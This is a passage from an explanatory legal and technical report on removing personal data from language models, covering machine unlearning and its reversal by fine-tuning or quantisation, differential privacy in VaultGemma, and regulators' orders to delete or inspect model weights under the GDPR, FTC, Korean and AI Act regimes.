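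Harmless data can have the same effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model forgot a passage from a *Harry Potter* novel and reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues made a model forget the names of ten TOFU authors. Fine-tuning it on further questions about the same authors brought back few or none of the forgotten names, while fine-tuning it on questions that asked for other authors' names in the same format brought back many more, sometimes after only a few steps.

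This could easily happen by accident. A company might fine-tune an unlearned model on its own staff directory, with questions such as "What is Jan Nowak's phone number?", and bring back Anna's number without mentioning her. Yoon and colleagues reduced the effect by rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resists relearning better than older ones, but not as well as retraining.

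Forgotten content can return without further training. Companies often quantise models, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. A common 4-bit format then rounds every weight in the group to a multiple of 0.1. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.31, rounding erases the change because both values become 0.3. Unlearning methods make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can undo many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that methods designed to preserve usefulness left 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

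Khan and Sohel tested seven methods on TOFU and found the same problem. Gradient ascent left the model with 2.8% accuracy on the forgotten authors, but 4-bit rounding raised this to 26.2%. No method combined forgetting, reasonable accuracy on the other authors and resistance to rounding. Their own method resisted rounding, but its accuracy on the other authors was only about 4.5%, compared with 52% for gradient ascent. The effect seems to depend on the set-up, because it didn't appear when they merged the unlearning changes into the main weights before rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also reports that merging first helps considerably.

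The return of forgotten content after quantisation may be fixable. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), one older method's score on a MUSE measure of forgotten content rose from 0 to 71 after 4-bit rounding, while a new method's score stayed below 1. The aim is to match a model retrained without the data, which scored 14, so the new method's lower score is not necessarily better. An unusually low score could itself reveal that someone had asked for deletion. Relearning is the more serious problem, because it suggests that the information remained in the weights after unlearning.

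### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that "unlearning" covers two goals: removal, which eliminates the effect of particular training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Gradient-based forgetting and editing mostly count as suppression, even though they change the weights, because researchers judge them by the model's answers and can't guarantee that the information is gone.

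Removing data from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A developer can suppress Anna's number while the weights retain it. It can also remove every page about her illness and still have a model that infers the illness from what a user says about her and what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It could still draw Mickey Mouse because some of the pictures were holiday photographs from Disney World.

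They also argue that a model might generate a phone number even after the developer has removed it from the data. This example is much weaker, because a model that has never seen Anna's number can produce it only by luck. Removing every copy would therefore, in practice, also suppress the number. Removal and suppression differ most for facts that a model can infer.

Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon, and recommend that regulators ask for reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. Several of them worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from such a standard, but the relearning experiments largely support their technical argument. Their suggestion that people often really care about suppression is less convincing under the GDPR, which also regulates storage. They accept that suppression may be irrelevant if someone complains that a developer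 trained on their data without consent.

### Preventing retention before training

A developer can do more for Anna before training, because removing her data afterwards is so difficult. Deduplication, which removes repeated passages, takes little compute compared with training, but it mainly catches identical or similar text. If Anna's number appears on ten differently worded pages, all ten may remain in the training data. Developers also repeat good sources on purpose. Google's data mixture for Gemma 2 could include the same document up to seven times.

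Masking replaces details such as phone numbers with a placeholder, so the model is never trained on them. It works best for details with a recognisable format. A program can find most phone numbers, but deciding whether "the plumber on Long Street went bankrupt" identifies someone would be hard to automate. Masking too much also removes information that users legitimately want, such as a company's phone number.

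**Differential privacy** doesn't depend on a filter to recognise personal details. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record. A training procedure *M* is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The usual way to achieve this is to calculate the gradient separately for each record, shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, and add random noise to the total before changing the weights.

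The definition closely resembles that of certified unlearning. If Anna's details were in only one record, the model already meets the certified standard for deleting that record, so the developer doesn't have to change anything.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter open-weight model that it pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \leq 2$ and $\delta \leq 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

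Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, one sequence can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. Suppose that, without Anna's page, the chance of training a model that readily gives out her number would be one in a million. With the page in one sequence, the chance is at most about 7.4 in a million. If the page appears in *k* sequences, the factor becomes $e^{2k}$. For five sequences it is about 22,000, so the guarantee allows a chance of up to about 2%. The actual chance may be lower, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the page is repeated.

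Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, write that the model essentially can't provide a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that it would be better to protect all of each user's data together where a developer can tell which data belong to whom. Developers can rarely tell this for web pages. The guarantee applies to each sequence, so it falls short of the EDPB's test, which protects people.

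Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, even when they counted continuations with small errors as matches. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some text.

The cost in performance was large, as a comparison with a similar-sized Google model and an OpenAI model from 2019 shows.

| Model | Parameters | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) |
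|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 11.2% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 39.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 6.0% | 47.9% |

The loss on trivia is unsurprising, because a method that keeps a model from learning rare facts about Anna also keeps it from learning other rare facts. But the model also makes false claims in place of the facts it hasn't learned. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write articles on scientific topics and checked each claim. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Differential privacy could therefore protect Anna's real details while making false statements about her more likely, which is a problem under the GDPR's right to rectification.

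No larger model pre-trained in this way seems to have appeared since. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters using differential privacy, but this protects only the fine-tuning data. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still presented VaultGemma as the evidence that the technique works at production scale. The technique therefore remains untested on the models behind the largest chatbots.

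### What a developer could certify

An authority can't tell from the weights alone which data a developer used. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that different datasets can produce the same model. They conclude that a developer can credibly claim only to have run a particular procedure, which an auditor can then check.

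Statistical audits can add some evidence about whether a model has unlearned data. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a Google test that measures whether an unlearned model behaves more like the original or more like a retrained one. Stricter tests, which look for any difference from a retrained model, wrongly failed models that Google had properly retrained. The new test passed those models. Of the approximate unlearning methods Google examined, it passed only one, which trains the model on random labels for the data to be forgotten. Google used simplified versions of the methods, and Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, notes that Google hasn't validated the test on large language models. The test also needs a retrained model for comparison, so a developer who uses it still has to retrain.

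The methods would support very different statements to an authority:

| Method | What the developer could honestly certify | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | It trained the current weights without the listed pages. | Whether it found every page about the person, and what the model can infer |
| Sharded training | It retrained every affected shard without the listed pages. | The same |
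| Gradient-based forgetting | It ran a named procedure, after which specified tests no longer produced the data. | Whether the weights still hold the data, and whether fine-tuning or quantisation would bring them back |
| Editing | The model now answers the listed questions differently. | Other wordings, and facts that imply the old answer |
| Deduplication and masking | It processed the training data with named tools that have a measured error rate. | Details that the tools missed |
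| Differential privacy | No single record can affect the model beyond a proven limit. | Details that appear in several records |

An authority could check a claim of retraining or sharded training against the developer's file lists and training logs. For gradient-based forgetting, it should also ask for tests of the model after further fine-tuning and at every numerical precision in which the developer supplies it.

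## Orders to delete or withdraw a whole model

An authority that can't get one person's data out of a model's weights can order the developer to delete the weights. Regulators in the United States and South Korea have made companies destroy models, but mostly small ones built for a single purpose, such as recognising faces. European authorities have a similar power, but their main cases about large language models have led to pauses, product changes and a fine that a court later annulled, not to the destruction of any weights.

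### The power to order deletion under the GDPR

Two of the corrective powers in Article 58(2) of the GDPR could take a model out of use, though the article doesn't mention models. If the weights hold personal data, a ban on processing would cover both storing and running the weights. An authority can also order erasure even if nobody has requested it.

The EDPB reads these powers as including an order to erase "the AI model itself", but it puts milder measures first. An authority might impose a fine, temporarily limit processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can consider ordering the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The CNIL likewise reserves retraining and removal for serious incidents.

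An order to delete or withdraw a whole model must be proportionate. The factors the EDPB lists are the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and the volume of personal data. Authorities may also consider what the developer could do instead, such as retraining the model.

These factors are easy to apply to a small model. Suppose a clinic uses patient records without a lawful basis to train a model that predicts missed appointments. All the training data are sensitive and were used unlawfully, and the clinic can build a replacement in an afternoon, so deletion is clearly proportionate. With a large language model, the factors conflict. The volume of personal data is far greater, which favours deletion, but a replacement is extremely expensive and thousands of other companies may have built products on the model. The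 EDPB doesn't rank the factors, so a developer that scraped more data to build a bigger model could have a better argument against deletion than the clinic. An authority could reduce this problem by letting the developer run the old model until a lawfully trained one is ready, and then requiring deletion.

### The EDPB's three scenarios

Deletion is only one possible consequence of unlawful training. The Irish authority had also asked the EDPB whether anyone may keep using a model whose developer had no lawful basis for training it. The EDPB's answer depends on who uses the model and whether the weights retain personal data. It doesn't cover other breaches, such as failing to inform people.

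In scenario 1, the weights retain personal data and the developer runs the model itself. If an authority orders the developer to delete the unlawfully processed data, the developer can't keep processing them by running the model. Without such an order, running the model is not automatically unlawful. The authority has to examine whether training and deployment have separate purposes, and how far the missing lawful basis for training affects deployment. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run its chatbot, the unlawful training weighs against that claim, for instance because people could not have expected this use of their data.

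In scenario 2, a different company deploys the model. That company must be able to show that its own processing is lawful, so it should check how the developer made the model. The EDPB suggests asking where the data came from, whether they were obtained through a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough for riskier uses. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but authorities need not treat this declaration as conclusive.

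A published finding against a developer could therefore do considerable damage even without a deletion order, because its customers could no longer claim they hadn't known about the breach. They would not necessarily have to stop using the model, because the EDPB lets authorities consider the severity of the original breach and any safeguards the customer can't remove, such as the developer's own filters.

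In scenario 3, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the developer can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This is the most contestable of the EDPB's answers, because a company could scrape data it had no right to use, train with methods that keep personal data out of the weights, and still keep the model.

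The EDPB adds that authorities can still act against the training itself. It refers back to its general list of measures, which includes deleting the model, but it's unclear whether an authority could order deletion here, because the erasure power in Article 58(2) covers personal data and an anonymous model contains none. National law may be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules, though this too concerns the data and not necessarily a model trained on them.

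### Everalbum and the FTC's deletion settlements

US practice has followed a different principle, under which it does not matter what the weights contain. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and everything derived from them. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, this included "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from the data. The US law firm Mintz (2024) quotes FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who said that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it. On this reasoning, a company that trained a model unlawfully and then anonymised it would still have to delete the model.

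The best-documented case is that of Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever and developed face recognition technology. The FTC accused the company of misleading users about their biometric data. The settlement, set out in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, became final in May 2021 and required Everalbum to destroy three kinds of material.

| Material | Deadline | Whether a user's consent could save it |
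|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days | No |
| Face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a face | 90 days | Yes, if the user expressly agreed |
| Models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information | 90 days | No |

The wording on models is so broad that, read literally, it would cover a model trained on ten million licensed pictures and one photo from the app.

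The Everalbum settlement is good evidence that a regulator can get a company to destroy a model because of how the company made it. It doesn't support the view that weights hold personal information, because nobody had to show that the weights contained anyone's face. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it waived the requirement that the FTC set out findings of fact and conclusions of law.

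The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's word that it had complied. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records, interview staff who agreed, and have its representatives pose as customers. These powers are useful for detecting a product that is still on sale, but less useful for finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a backup drive.

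The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report, and the FTC agreed (World Privacy Forum, *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, 2021). The company, by then renamed Paravision, filed the report in 2022. The public version covers all three deletions in one sentence, which confirms that Paravision submitted its sworn statements on time. It doesn't explain how the company identified the affected models or mention any outside check. Parts of the report are redacted, so the FTC may know more than the public does.

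Paravision stayed in business after losing the models. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms by the time the order became final. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020. In its compliance report, Paravision wrote that it trained its current products on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent, and that its technology ranked among the best in the world. A deletion order removes the weights, but the company keeps its code, its staff and what they learned from building the first version. The order worked if the FTC wanted Paravision to start again with lawful data, but it probably did not remove the whole benefit of the unlawful data.

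### The FTC's retreat from deletion

In December 2023 the FTC extended the remedy beyond unlawful data collection. Its settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over an allegedly discriminatory use of AI required the company to delete algorithms. Mintz took this as a sign that the FTC would order model deletion more often.

The FTC has since moved away from ordering deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that deleting data and algorithms was a common remedy under the former chair, Lina Khan, in settlements with companies including General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon. On 30 March 2026, the commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as "the more extreme measures", but said all options remained available. A recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required no deletion.

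On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an unrelated company nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy. Under the settlement, OkCupid and its affiliate Match may not misrepresent their data practices, but they don't have to pay anything, delete anything or get anyone else to delete anything.

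The recipient was Clarifai, a facial-recognition company that was not a party to the settlement. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. By then it had held the photos for almost twelve years. It did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company seems to know whether other models derived from them still exist.

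The FTC may also reopen older settlements. Following President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, the agency received instructions to review its past orders and seek to change or withdraw those that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. It has already reversed an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order restricted the sale of a tool for writing customer reviews and did not concern deletion, so the reversal is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat an order like Everalbum's.

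### South Korea's order against Alipay

The South Korean case is closer to a contested ruling because the regulator imposed the deletion instead of negotiating it. On 22 January 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025) ordered Alipay's Singapore company to destroy a model that scored users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app. The score indicated whether a customer was likely to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store.

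Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about some 16 million users on three occasions to build the model. The information included account balances, recent payments and hashed phone numbers (scrambled into codes). From June 2019 to May 2024, it sent data every day, which Alipay used to calculate scores and update the model. These daily transfers eventually covered about 40 million people. Kakao Pay had not obtained valid consent for any of this, and it even sent the data of customers with Android phones.

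The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It didn't fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the model, which the PIPC justified as a way to address the root cause of the violations. Like the FTC, the PIPC based its order on the origin of the data and did not analyse what the weights contained. Its announcement doesn't mention a deadline or a way to check Alipay's compliance.

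This was a very easy case for deletion. Kakao Pay was the only Korean payment service that used the scoring system for Apple, so the model had one narrow purpose and apparently no lawful training data worth saving. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional association, nevertheless sees it as a precedent that puts South Korea ahead of Europe, where authorities had focused on the underlying data. Min's account of a later case suggests some caution about that view. In April 2025 the PIPC ordered DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a large language model, to stop unlawful transfers and delete the data it had already exported, but Min doesn't mention any order to delete DeepSeek's model.

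A court ruling has since supported the PIPC's view that the transfers were unlawful. On 11 June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own fine and corrective order. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court held that users had agreed to the use of their data for purposes such as identification and billing, not for scores. The judges did not have to decide whether destroying Alipay's model was a proportionate response.

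### Italy's case against OpenAI

Europe's first major intervention against a large language model was a ban on processing, not a deletion order. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. PPC Land (2026) recounts that a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations, and that the Garante was also concerned about lawful basis, transparency and children's access. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes.

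The ban did not change the model's weights, and people elsewhere kept using them. But within weeks it led OpenAI to publish a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduce age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Among other breaches, it found that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis. If the models' weights retained personal data, the case fits the EDPB's scenario 1, but the Garante did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain them. It decided the case about six weeks before the EDPB adopted its opinion.

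The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023. On 15 February 2024, the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before then. As ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains, the court replied that only a final decision fixes jurisdiction. Otherwise, a judge would have to examine the type of infringement before knowing which authority could investigate it.

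The court did not consider whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. That question now presumably falls to the Irish authority. Other national authorities had already sent it their files, according to PPC Land. The Garante told the press in March that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasoning, which came out on 28 May. ADVANT Nctm's analysis in June doesn't mention an appeal.

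Under the judgment, a developer can in practice move a pending case to another EU country by opening an office there and obtaining recognition for it before the final decision. The first authority then has to hand over the file. A developer facing a deletion order would have more time to do this, because such an order needs much more technical groundwork than a fine.

### Stopping training before it starts

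The Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission, has mostly intervened earlier, at the training stage. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts from the EU. Two months later it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop this use permanently, and the case ended in September 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum calls the case the first in which a lead authority used such powers against an AI product.

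In May 2025 Meta resumed its plans to train on people's posts, with clearer notices, an easier way to object, steps to remove identifying details and filters on outputs. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne declined to stop it. Before training, the court could have protected the posts just by telling Meta to wait, but once a model had been trained on them, anyone who objected would have to show that the weights retained personal data or persuade an authority to order retraining or deletion.

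The Irish Data Protection Commission may face that problem with Grok. On 11 April 2025 it announced a formal inquiry into X, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data to train* (2025). The inquiry is meant to determine whether X lawfully processed EU users' public posts to train the Grok models (Data Protection Commission, 2025). A finding against X would raise the question of what should happen to those models, even if X promised to stop using the posts.

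More recent Irish action has again focused on future training. In November 2026, X suspended the use of information about third parties that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*). On 4 December, the Commission announced that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and related training (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). Pauses like these are easier for everyone than deletion, but they don't change what existing weights retain.

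### Models that retire before the ruling

Enforcement is slow compared with the life of a large language model. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, after about two years in service, without an order from any authority. The Garante issued its fine 19 months after its ban, when GPT-3.5 had already been retired. The Canadian offices published their findings in May 2026, more than a year after GPT-4's retirement. Alipay's scoring model, by contrast, dated from 2018 and was still worth destroying in 2025. An order to delete one named language model would probably arrive after the developer had replaced it, so an authority that wants to affect a product in use has to act provisionally or write an order that covers successors.

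Retiring a model is also weaker than deleting it, because a company that stops offering it can still keep the weights, run them internally or use them to help train the next model.

### Copies and fine-tuned descendants

A developer that deletes a model has to find every copy. Training programs save the weights at regular intervals, engineers make backups, and cloud companies host copies for customers. An inspector can confirm that a particular file has been deleted but can't prove that no other copy exists, so the FTC asked Everalbum for sworn statements.

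A developer may have to keep some copies for legal reasons. The FTC let Everalbum keep material it needed as evidence in pending litigation, as long as it reported what it kept and destroyed the material afterwards. The same exception could let a chatbot developer facing a series of copyright lawsuits keep its model's weights for years.

Descendants are harder to deal with. When a company fine-tunes a model, it starts with the original weights *W* and makes a comparatively small change:

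$$W' = W + \Delta W$$

Deleting the original weights, *W*, does not affect a separate file that contains the fine-tuned weights, *W′*. The fine-tuned model will probably still hold much of what the original retained, including Anna Kowalska's phone number. Some developers save only the change, $\Delta W$, and add it to the original weights whenever they run the model. Deleting every copy of the original then disables the descendant too. An authority therefore needs to know how many descendants there are and how each one is stored.

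An order's wording determines which derived models it covers. The Everalbum order applied to any model the company had developed even partly with users' biometric information, which would include the company's own fine-tuned versions of such models. It bound the company, its successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with the company. It did not separately require the company to recall models from customers.

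Under the GDPR, a developer that erases personal data must normally tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB notes that this duty may apply to models. However, notifying a company that has fine-tuned the model doesn't delete that company's version. If the company refuses to act, the authority has to examine the company's own processing and may have to refer the case to an authority in another country.

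### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student has its own weights and may never be trained directly on the teacher's data, but it can still learn personal details if the teacher's answers contain them.

Suppose the teacher gives out Anna's number in one of every million answers, and the developer generates ten million answers to train the student. On average, ten of them will contain the number. If the answers are independent, the chance that none of them does is:

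$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$$

The number is therefore almost certain to appear in the student's training data, with ten repetitions expected. Noor and colleagues found that this is enough for some small models to memorise a detail in fine-tuning. If the developer generates only 10,000 answers, the number has about a 1% chance of appearing. The developer could also filter out phone numbers before training the student. Whether a distilled model inherits personal data depends on these choices, so an authority can't infer it from knowing which model the student was distilled from and would have to test the student.

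Under the FTC's principle, a company should also delete a distilled model, because it would otherwise still be profiting from the unlawful data. The Cambridge Analytica order covered any work product that originated even partly from the data, so it could plausibly cover a distilled model. The Everalbum order is easier to dispute, since a company could argue that it had developed the distilled model with another model's answers and not with biometric information. The GDPR would apply to the distilled model only if its weights held personal data or its developer had processed personal data unlawfully while training it.

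### Openly released weights

A deletion order has the least effect on weights that the developer has published, because it doesn't reach other people's copies. The developer usually doesn't know who has those copies, so it can't notify the holders individually.

Italy's ban on DeepSeek shows that withdrawing a service does not necessarily withdraw the model. The Garante banned DeepSeek's service for failing to engage with GDPR requirements, and the ban was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. But DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models. An Italian company that downloaded them before the ban, or obtains them from another site, can run them on its own computers without connecting to DeepSeek. To stop this, the Garante would first have to establish that the weights on the company's server hold personal data, and then act against the company as a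 controller in its own right.

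## Regulators' power to look inside a model

Before acting against a model's weights, an authority usually has to find out what they contain. If the developer has published the weights, the authority can download them and run its own tests. Otherwise it needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. European regulators have broad powers of this kind, but no data protection authority seems to have published an account of examining the weights of a large language model.

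### What the GDPR allows

Under Article 58(1) of the GDPR, a data protection authority investigating a company can carry out audits and order the company to provide any information the authority requires. It can obtain access to "all personal data and to all information necessary" for its tasks. It can also enter the company's premises and access its data processing equipment, although national law may require a court's permission first. A company that refuses access risks a fine at the GDPR's higher level.

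Because the article doesn't mention weights, a developer could object that its weights are anonymous, that the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, and that the authority therefore has no right to inspect them. This objection is weak because the article lists "all information necessary" separately from personal data, so an authority can demand information that isn't personal. It is also circular, because the authority can't accept that the weights are anonymous until it has checked. Similarly, if a hospital publishes statistics it says are anonymous, the authority has to be able to look at them to find out whether they are.

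Authorities can still investigate a developer that has made its model anonymous. Training on personal data is itself processing, so the developer was a controller at that stage, regardless of what the model's weights hold now. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), a presentation by the Board's secretariat, notes that authorities "always have the power to intervene" over processing in the development phase.

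The word "necessary" limits this power, though. An authority should be able to explain why documents or queries would not be enough. This is fairly easy under the EDPB's test, which covers extraction of personal data from the parameters. It would be much harder under the Hamburg authority's 2024 view, which gives an authority little reason to search the weights for personal data.

The power is least certain for a company that only stores a model somebody else trained. Article 58(1) applies to controllers and processors, and if the weights hold no personal data, storing them does not make the company either one. An authority would probably turn to the developer instead, or download the weights itself if they are public. No court seems to have ruled on this.

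A company subject to the GDPR has to answer an order for information wherever its servers are, but an authority can't send its own inspectors into a data centre in another country. To inspect weights stored on servers in the United States, a European authority would in practice have to ask for remote access or a copy.

A data protection authority may not need to insist on inspecting a model's weights, because it can treat a claim of anonymity as unproven if the developer won't let anyone check them. But a developer may be able to satisfy the authority with paperwork, because the developer supplies the evidence on the European Data Protection Board's list for assessing anonymity, and internal audits count as well as external ones. An authority that relied on this list alone could approve a model that no outsider had examined.

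### What the Canadian investigators examined

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its three partners describe in some detail how they investigated OpenAI. They used four kinds of source:

- written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, which included the results of the company's internal evaluations
- interviews with several employees, held online, at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and at the federal office in Gatineau
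- tests of ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024
- public sources such as news articles and research papers, which the offices used for context and not as evidence for their findings

The list does not include inspecting the model's weights. In the laboratory, the investigators worked from a user's perspective. They created accounts, checked how often ChatGPT warned that it could be wrong, tried the data export tool, and explored how OpenAI decides who is a public figure. They were therefore testing the whole system, including its filters, and many of their tests did not concern what the model had retained.

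These methods suited most of the investigation, because documents and interviews are good evidence of whether a company obtained consent, informed people or had a schedule for deleting data. But the offices also had to consider OpenAI's statements that its models store no copies of their training data and that the company can't remove one person's information. The published method includes no independent technical check of either statement, and the offices had chosen not to rely on outside research as evidence.

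The problem is greater for the newer safeguards that led the federal office to declare the case conditionally resolved. OpenAI had applied them only to models released after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The offices considered whether the safeguards were adequate, but they did not assess the newer models and ran laboratory tests only on the two older ones. The federal office therefore seems to have relied mainly on OpenAI's description of how well the safeguards work.

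Distance may be part of the explanation. The federal commissioner can enter an organisation's premises and examine its records, but this is little help when the premises are in California. OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy law could not apply to anything it did before launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no establishment or employees in Canada. The offices rejected this argument, but their visit to San Francisco presumably depended on OpenAI's agreement.

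Other authorities don't seem to have gone further. The FTC relied on sworn statements to confirm that Everalbum had deleted its models. The CNIL has probably come closest to inspecting weights, since it helped build PANAME, which supports white-box tests. In the trials, however, the volunteers tested their own models.

### Access to general-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission separate powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that developers have to keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. It can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

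Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Source code is the program that trains or runs the model, and is separate from the weights. The code would be the same whether or not the training data had included Anna Kowalska's phone number, so an inspector who had only the code would learn almost nothing about what the model had retained.

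The Commission dealt with this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, part of an online guide to the Act by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The access that the Commission requests may include:

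- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction, which seems to cover reading and changing activations
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission must specify what access it wants, on what conditions and by when, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

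These rules are much more explicit about weights than the GDPR is. A developer who argued that the Commission has gone too far would probably fail. Implementing rules can only fill in the details of Article 92, which never mentions weights, but the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad, and the article gives source code only as an example.

The main limit on Article 92 is that the Commission can use it only to check compliance with obligations under the AI Act and to investigate systemic risks. A model that gives out a plumber's phone number doesn't obviously raise either issue. Anna could not rely on Article 92 to get the weights examined, and the authority handling her complaint would have to use its own powers under the GDPR.

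### Access to AI systems

Other parts of the Act concern systems, especially those it classifies as high-risk, such as certain systems used in recruitment or migration control. National market surveillance authorities supervise most of these. Article 74 gives the authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

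Article 74 of the AI Act covers access to training data, which would be very useful to anyone testing for memorisation, but it doesn't mention weights. For certain high-risk systems used in policing, border management and justice, member states must give the supervisory role to a data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions. A data protection authority with this role could obtain the training data under the AI Act and access to the developer's equipment under the GDPR.

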